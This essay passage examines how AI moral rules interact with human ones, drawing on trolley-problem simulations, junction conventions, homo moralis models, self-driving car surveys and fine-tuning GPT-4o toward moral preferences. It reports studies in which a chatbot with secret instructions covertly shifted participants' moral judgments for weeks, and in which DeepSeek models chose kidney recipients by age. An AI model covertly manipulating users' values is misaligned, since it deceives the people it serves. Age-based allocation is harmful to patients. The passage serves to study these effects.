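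A numerical score can hide the choice of a moral standard. Rosen and colleagues built 98 small simulated worlds in which agents trained by trial and error face variations on the trolley problem. In one of them, a robot can do nothing and let five people die, flip a switch so that three die, or push one person onto the track, which saves the rest. The designer ranks the norms that apply, and the top norm gets so much weight that no success on the lower ones can make up for breaking it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1:

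score = (200 × success on the top norm + 1 × success on the lower norm) ÷ 201

Success on "minimise harm" starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for each death, and success on "do no personal harm" is 0 for a push and 1 otherwise.

| Action | Deaths | Score if "do no personal harm" comes first | Score if "minimise harm" comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
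| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The same push can score almost nothing or score best, depending on a ranking the designer chose before the robot moved. Rosen and colleagues report that standard methods for training safe agents have key limitations in these worlds. This finding shows that the methods can fail to follow a given ranking, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is right. The ranking is lexicographic, like the DeepSeek models' preference for younger patients.

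Two reasoners can also disagree while sharing all their values. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat a moral decision as a calculation that nobody has the time or memory to finish. A reasoner has to limit its breadth, meaning how many people and relationships it considers separately, and its depth, meaning how far ahead it follows the consequences. With a depth of *H* steps, it estimates the value of an action as

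*U*₀ + *γU*₁ + *γ*²*U*₂ + … + *γᴴU_H*

Here *U* is the welfare of everyone affected at each step, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later welfare count for less. A reasoner with limited breadth has to put people into groups and treat everyone in a group alike.

As an invented example, suppose two doctors both want one kidney to do the most good. Patient A would gain a point of benefit a year for 30 years. Patient B would gain a point a year for 20 years, and her two children would each gain half a point a year for the first five. (To keep the sums simple, later benefits count in full.)

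| What the doctor considers | Patient A | Patient B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients only, for 30 years | 30 | 20 | A |
| The patients and the children, for 5 years | 5 | 10 | B |
| Everyone, for 30 years | 30 | 25 | A |

The doctor who includes the children but looks only five years ahead loses 5 points compared with the full calculation. Kanwal and colleagues call such a loss moral regret. Neither shortcut is always better, because if the children benefited for 15 years, B's total would be 35 and the doctor who ignored them would lose 5 points instead.

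Kanwal and colleagues conclude that training machines to copy human verdicts would also copy human limits. A machine with more memory and time could consider effects on more people, further into the future, and might reach a verdict that its users would accept if they could do the same. A machine that disagrees with people is therefore not necessarily wrong, but anyone who defends a particular machine on these grounds has to show that it did consider more. In the kidney study, the DeepSeek models had the same facts as the people and chose by age whenever the patients' ages differed, which looks more like a cruder shortcut than a fuller consideration of the facts.

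The argument also depends on the reasoners agreeing on what counts as a benefit and judging actions entirely by their consequences. A witness who refuses to report his brother may have thought through the effects on everyone and still believe he owes his brother loyalty. More computing power would not resolve his disagreement with a model that ranks fairness above loyalty.

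## What does a society lose when people and machines follow different moral rules?

A machine whose moral judgments differ from people's can still be a good adviser. The difference causes more trouble when people have to share a road or a budget with the machine, because the result then depends on both rules, and rules that work well separately can fail together.

### Two good rules at one junction

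Two cars reach a junction at the same moment from neighbouring roads. Human drivers give way to the car on their right. In this invented example, self-driving cars give way to the car on their left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, because exactly one car waits. But when a human driver meets a self-driving car, both go if the human is on the self-driving car's right, and both wait if the human is on its left.

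When a share *p* of the cars are machines and cars meet at random,

share of mixed meetings = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

because either car can be the machine. The table shows 100 meetings. As in the earlier four-way stop example, a smooth meeting costs 3 seconds in total and a standoff costs 20.

| Share of machines | Both cars wait | Both cars go | Delay, leaving out cases where both go |
|---|---|---|---|
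| 0% | 0 | 0 | 300 seconds |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 426 seconds |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 650 seconds |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 426 seconds |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 300 seconds |

When one car in ten is a machine, 18 per cent of meetings are between a person and a machine, and when the numbers are equal, half are. The rarer group encounters the other rule more often. If machines make up a tenth of cars, a person encounters the machine rule in one meeting out of ten, while a machine encounters the human rule in nine out of ten, so its operator has a strong reason to adopt the human rule. When nine cars in ten are machines, it is the remaining human drivers who have a strong reason to switch.

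Real drivers would do better than this, because they can recognise a driverless car and learn how it behaves. If people gave way to the left whenever they faced a machine, the mismatch would disappear. This requires that people can tell the car is driverless and that every company uses the same rule. Disclosing that a car is driverless therefore helps here, although disclosure can reduce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

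Few people think giving way to the right is a moral truth, although they blame drivers who ignore it. The same problem can arise with rules that have more moral content. If people expect some bluffing in a negotiation and a machine seller always states its true lowest price, a human buyer may mistake it for a bluff and walk away from a deal that would have suited both sides.

### How moral must a player be to contribute?

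Sometimes both sides know what to expect, but one cares more about the common good. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe a moral person, *homo moralis*, who judges an action partly by what it would actually bring her and partly by what it would bring her if others acted the same way. The weight she gives to the second consideration is a number, κ (kappa). It is 0 for a selfish person and 1 for someone who fully follows Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules she could want everyone to follow.

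In a larger group, a moral person imagines each of the others switching to her strategy with probability κ, as Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) explain in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*. She does not believe that they will actually switch. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) points out that this moral concern has a similar effect, mathematically, to the false belief that one's own action changes other people's. It may therefore be hard to tell from someone's choices whether she has this concern or holds the false belief.

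In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, contributing one unit costs her 1 and returns 0.4. If each of the other three also contributed a unit with probability κ, she would get back another 3κ × 0.4, or 1.2κ. So she contributes if

0.4 + 1.2κ > 1, which means κ > 0.5

This threshold is the same whatever the others actually do. For other groups the condition is

κ > (number of players − multiplier) ÷ (multiplier × (number of players − 1))

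With the same multiplier, a weight above 0.25 is enough in a pair, while in a very large group she needs about 0.625.

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated κ at 0.10 from the choices of 112 people in three kinds of game, and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure as a benchmark. A weight that low would not make anyone contribute here, but people have other motives, and the same estimates show that they dislike ending up ahead of others. Wording also affects their behaviour. In experiments that Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, people's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the researchers called it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game".

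If one machine with a κ of 0.6 joins three selfish people who each keep their 10 units, it contributes all 10 of its own, and the group's total rises from 40 to 46. The three people end with 14 each, a combined gain of 12, while the machine's owner ends with 4, a loss of 6.

Her machine is better for society, but she would personally gain from one with κ below 0.5. Four moral machines would serve the group best, but each owner would gain by switching to a selfish one. Choosing how moral a machine should be is therefore itself a social dilemma, and a company that sells slightly less moral machines than its rivals may win their customers.

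### The car that other people should buy

Self-driving cars can create the same dilemma. Imagine a crash that must kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, and suppose you are equally likely to be any of the 11 people. Your risk of dying depends on which cars you and everyone else have bought:

| | Others' cars minimise deaths | Others' cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Your car minimises deaths** | 1 in 11 | 11 in 11 |
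| **Your car protects its passenger** | 0 | 10 in 11 |

A protective car lowers your own risk of dying by 1 in 11, whatever cars other people buy. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 10 in 11 instead of 1 in 11. *Homo moralis* gives a weight, κ, to what would happen if everyone chose as she does. The car that minimises deaths adds 1/11 to her risk as a passenger and, with that weight applied, takes κ × 10/11 off her risk as a pedestrian, so she would choose it if κ were above 0.1. With one pedestrian instead of ten, no weight would be high enough.

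*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) found much the same conflict in six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Participants who imagined riding with a family member still leaned towards saving more lives, but their median likelihood of buying the car, on a scale from 1 to 100, was 19 if it would sacrifice them both and 50 if it would protect them.

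A government could require every self-driving car to minimise deaths. Participants disliked this idea, and their median likelihood of buying such a car fell from 59 without the rule to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the rule could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. As a made-up example, suppose that replacing human drivers would cut a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 200, and that the rule would save another five lives a year. If the rule delayed the change by one year, 800 more people would die, and the rule would take 160 years to save that many.

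These answers are more than ten years old, and the participants were imagining a product they could not yet buy. People may also behave better than they say they would. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) found that participants in a virtual driving study generally spared the greater number, and the study included a condition involving self-sacrifice. But steering a virtual car puts nobody at risk and differs from choosing a car for one's family. The spread of robotaxis may matter more, because passengers do not buy the car or choose its rule, so the operator chooses the rule for everyone.

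### A machine that can only cooperate

So far, moral machines have only disadvantaged their owners because nobody else changed their behaviour. An owner can gain if other people see that her machine cannot cheat them. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each person picks either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unrestricted one, and sees the other's pick before acting. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

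Some people in the model are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who like to cooperate with anyone likely enough to do the same. They can't tell the two types apart, so without AI they cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population, given these payoffs and the strength of preference in Ao and Wu's illustration. If they make up 40 per cent, everybody defects and earns 1.

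When both moral and unrestricted AI become available, 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators choose the moral one. Other conditional cooperators, including those with unrestricted AI, cooperate with them, and they earn 1.2 on average. The conditional cooperators who keep an unrestricted AI earn 1.56. Selfish people earn 2.12, because they exploit every moral AI they meet. Everyone gains, the selfish most of all, and the average for the whole population rises from 1 to about 1.8.

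Ao and Wu then assume that the more successful type slowly becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls to one in six, at which point nobody uses the moral AI any more and everyone earns 1 again. The AI made people behave better at first, but it leaves the population with fewer cooperative people than before.

This is a theoretical result, and its weakest assumption is that values spread according to how much money their holders earn. Children also learn values from parents and teachers who did not get rich by following them. Still, the model identifies a loss that a short experiment would miss, because cooperation and average earnings both rise at first.

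### Teaching machines to ask "what if everyone did that?"

Lu and colleagues tested whether developers can give a language model a chosen degree of morality (κ). They trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with answers calculated for a player whose κ was 0.5. They trained a second version on answers for a purely selfish player.

| | Estimated κ |
|---|---|
| People | 0.10 |
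| GPT-4o without this training | 0.05 |
| Selfish version | 0.17 |
| Moral version | 0.41 |

The untrained model had a very low κ even though it cooperated as first mover 97 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people. It cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, whereas *homo moralis* stops cooperating when it would not be worthwhile for everyone to cooperate. The selfish version's κ moved in the wrong direction, and Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when a player expects others to act as it does.

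They also asked the models questions from the self-driving car surveys. The selfish version rated its willingness to buy a car that minimises deaths at 20 out of 100 with a family member on board, but at 87.5 with a coworker. The moral version gave nearly equal ratings of about 66 and 67. These answers show that the training carried over to a new topic, but because a model has no family and will never ride in the car, they don't show how it would act if it had something to lose.

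In a pricing experiment, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. When the instructions encouraged competition, two moral copies often charged slightly less than 1.47. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that moral preferences may make pricing more competitive.

But the formula for *homo moralis* implies the opposite. A seller who considers what her own profit would be if the other seller copied her will want both prices to be high. In a single round, two sellers with a κ of 0.5 would settle on a price of about 1.71. The moral copies may have picked up a general idea of good behaviour from their training, which would be welcome, but they did not apply the preference that the researchers meant to teach them. The formula would be a bad guide for pricing software, because it is based only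 on what happens if every player follows the rule, and the customers who pay the high prices are not players.

In *Designed to Cooperate*, Loke (2021) proposes a similar principle for delivery robots, self-driving cars and other machines that share public space. Each machine would choose the action that would have the best result if all of them took it. This differs from a rule of always trying to cooperate first. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. If the stag is worth more to each of them than a rabbit, both principles lead them to hunt the stag. If a rabbit is worth more, a hunter who always tries to cooperate first still goes after the stag, but one who follows Loke's principle goes after a rabbit.

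At a junction, no single action suits all the cars at once. The machines would have to choose a rule that works if everyone follows it, such as giving way to the right, and at least two such rules are equally good. Loke also recognises that a machine trying to cooperate may meet one that takes advantage of it.

### Advice that changes people's judgments

People's moral views may also shift when they talk to machines. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, when it sometimes argued for the push and sometimes against it.

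| Advice | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| From ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| From ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| From a "moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| From a "moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Neither giving reasons nor naming ChatGPT as the source made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. If so, a chatbot is no more persuasive than a human adviser, but it is much easier to consult.

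A chatbot can also give everyone the same advice. If half of these participants had read ChatGPT's reasons for pushing and half its reasons against, about 48 per cent would have approved of pushing. If it had advised them all to push, 70 per cent would have approved. A single widely used adviser can thus turn a minority view into a majority one, without the conflicting advice that would partly offset its influence. Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since begun to recognise the trolley dilemma and no longer takes sides, but they warn that chatbots may fail to recognise other moral problems.

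A single conversation with a chatbot can change people's moral judgments for at least two weeks, according to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In Hong Kong, 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their minds. When it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later, though this comparison involved only 26 people. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

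The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral discussions would not reveal this drift because those ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but an experiment that chose the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, so the study shows what an operator could do deliberately and does not measure the effects of ordinary use.

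Larger effects on society are still conjecture. Teng and colleagues worry that people's thinking may converge on the views of a few AI systems, but they did not measure the diversity of opinions. People who hand over moral decisions might also lose the skill of making them, just as automation erodes some practical skills through disuse. Or their judgment might improve if routine cases no longer wore them out. Researchers could test this by following two groups of nurses or caseworkers for a year, one with a machine adviser and one without, then giving both groups hard cases to decide on their own.

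Machines can also develop conventions among themselves. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired language-model agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Whole groups settled on one name without central direction. Some groups favoured particular names even when agents tested alone had shown no preference, and a committed minority could sometimes switch a group to another name. The names had no moral content, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so this is only indirect evidence about moral rules. Still, testing agents one at a time may not reveal how a large group of them will treat people.

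### When disagreement helps

Some differences between the moral rules of people and machines are worth keeping. An official who hands out public housing may favour a cousin without meaning to, and a program that ignores family ties can correct him. People have already decided that such an official should be impartial, so the program applies a standard they endorse but don't always meet. The argument is much weaker in private life, where many people consider loyalty to a relative a duty.

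Forcing machines to agree with people could also preserve people's mistakes. A machine that matched majority opinion in a slaveholding society would have defended slavery, and one trained on responses to the Moral Machine experiment would favor saving executives over homeless people. People who asked such machines for advice would hear their own prejudices repeated with apparent authority, whereas a machine that disagreed would give them a reason to reconsider.

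The benefit of a different view can be large when errors are independent. Suppose two officials and a program each judge 80 per cent of cases correctly, in the sense that people would accept the judgment after careful reflection. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right in 89.6 per cent of cases. If the program copies the officials' views and all three always agree, the vote is right in only 80 per cent. In practice their errors will overlap, so the gain will be smaller. The gain also depends on the program being about as accurate as the officials, because a program that is usually wrong would not improve the vote.

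These benefits come from machines whose judgments people can hear and reject. They do not carry over to a self-driving car at a junction, where the other driver has no time to consider whether the machine's judgment is right.

### Common rules, local rules and separate places

One remedy is to give all machines the same rules. In social dilemmas, no owner could then gain by choosing a less moral machine than her neighbour's. Korinek and Balwit argue that aligning machines with society requires enforcing existing norms on developers and operators, and designing new norms for the machines themselves. Loke suggests that robots should need a certificate of cooperative behaviour before they may use public space, though he doubts that tests could cover every situation. But if a common rule is flawed, every machine will share the flaw, and the car surveys suggest that people may reject machines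 that follow a rule they dislike.

Governments can sometimes make moral differences harmless by charging people for the damage they do. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, shoppers with different values of κ decide whether to buy goods that harm the environment. If a product does 50 euros' worth of damage and there is no tax, a selfish shopper ignores the damage, while one with a κ of 0.4 buys only if the product is worth at least 20 euros more to her than its price. If the government adds a 50-euro tax and pays the revenue back to everyone in equal shares, each purchase brings the public as much revenue as it does damage. The moral shopper then has no net harm to others to consider, so both shoppers decide in the same way.

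A congestion charge could do the same for robotaxis, so that generous and selfish routing software choose similar routes. But moral shoppers in the model react this way only if they know the government returns the money. If they don't know this and some are more moral than others, no single tax gets everyone's behaviour right. The method also requires a price for the harm, which people can agree on more easily for ten minutes of delay than for a death.

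Machines could instead adapt to the people around them. Loke imagines a city platform from which robots download the local rules of cooperation. Adapting to local customs suits coordination problems, where the best convention is usually the one people already follow. But in a social dilemma, a machine that copies free-riders will learn to free-ride. It may also copy a local prejudice, for example by giving way less often to people whom human drivers ignore. A city would therefore have to decide which customs its machines may copy. Customs about right of way are much safer to copy than customs about whom to serve first.

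The third possibility is to keep people and machines apart, or let people decide which machines they deal with. In the two-road example by Lazar and colleagues, giving human drivers and self-driving cars separate roads cut total travel time by four fifths. Separation can also protect cooperative people. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) reports that Alger and Weibull showed that *homo moralis* preferences can survive evolution when similar people meet more often than they would by chance (assortative matching).

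Ao and Wu find that a right to refuse can bring a similar benefit. If players may refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted, one possible outcome is that everyone chooses the moral AI, including selfish players, because nobody will deal with them otherwise. All players then earn 3, and the selfish lose their advantage. But the selfish still do better in some other possible outcomes under the same rule. Reaching the better outcome requires everyone to expect everyone else to refuse, which is itself a coordination problem.

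Refusing to deal with a machine works best between businesses that can choose their partners. A supplier can turn down a negotiating agent that does not disclose its rules, but a pedestrian cannot decline to share a crossing with a robotaxi, and someone who needs unemployment benefits usually has only one office to apply to. That office could let applicants choose a human decision-maker, but it would have to pay for enough staff that those who did so would not wait much longer.
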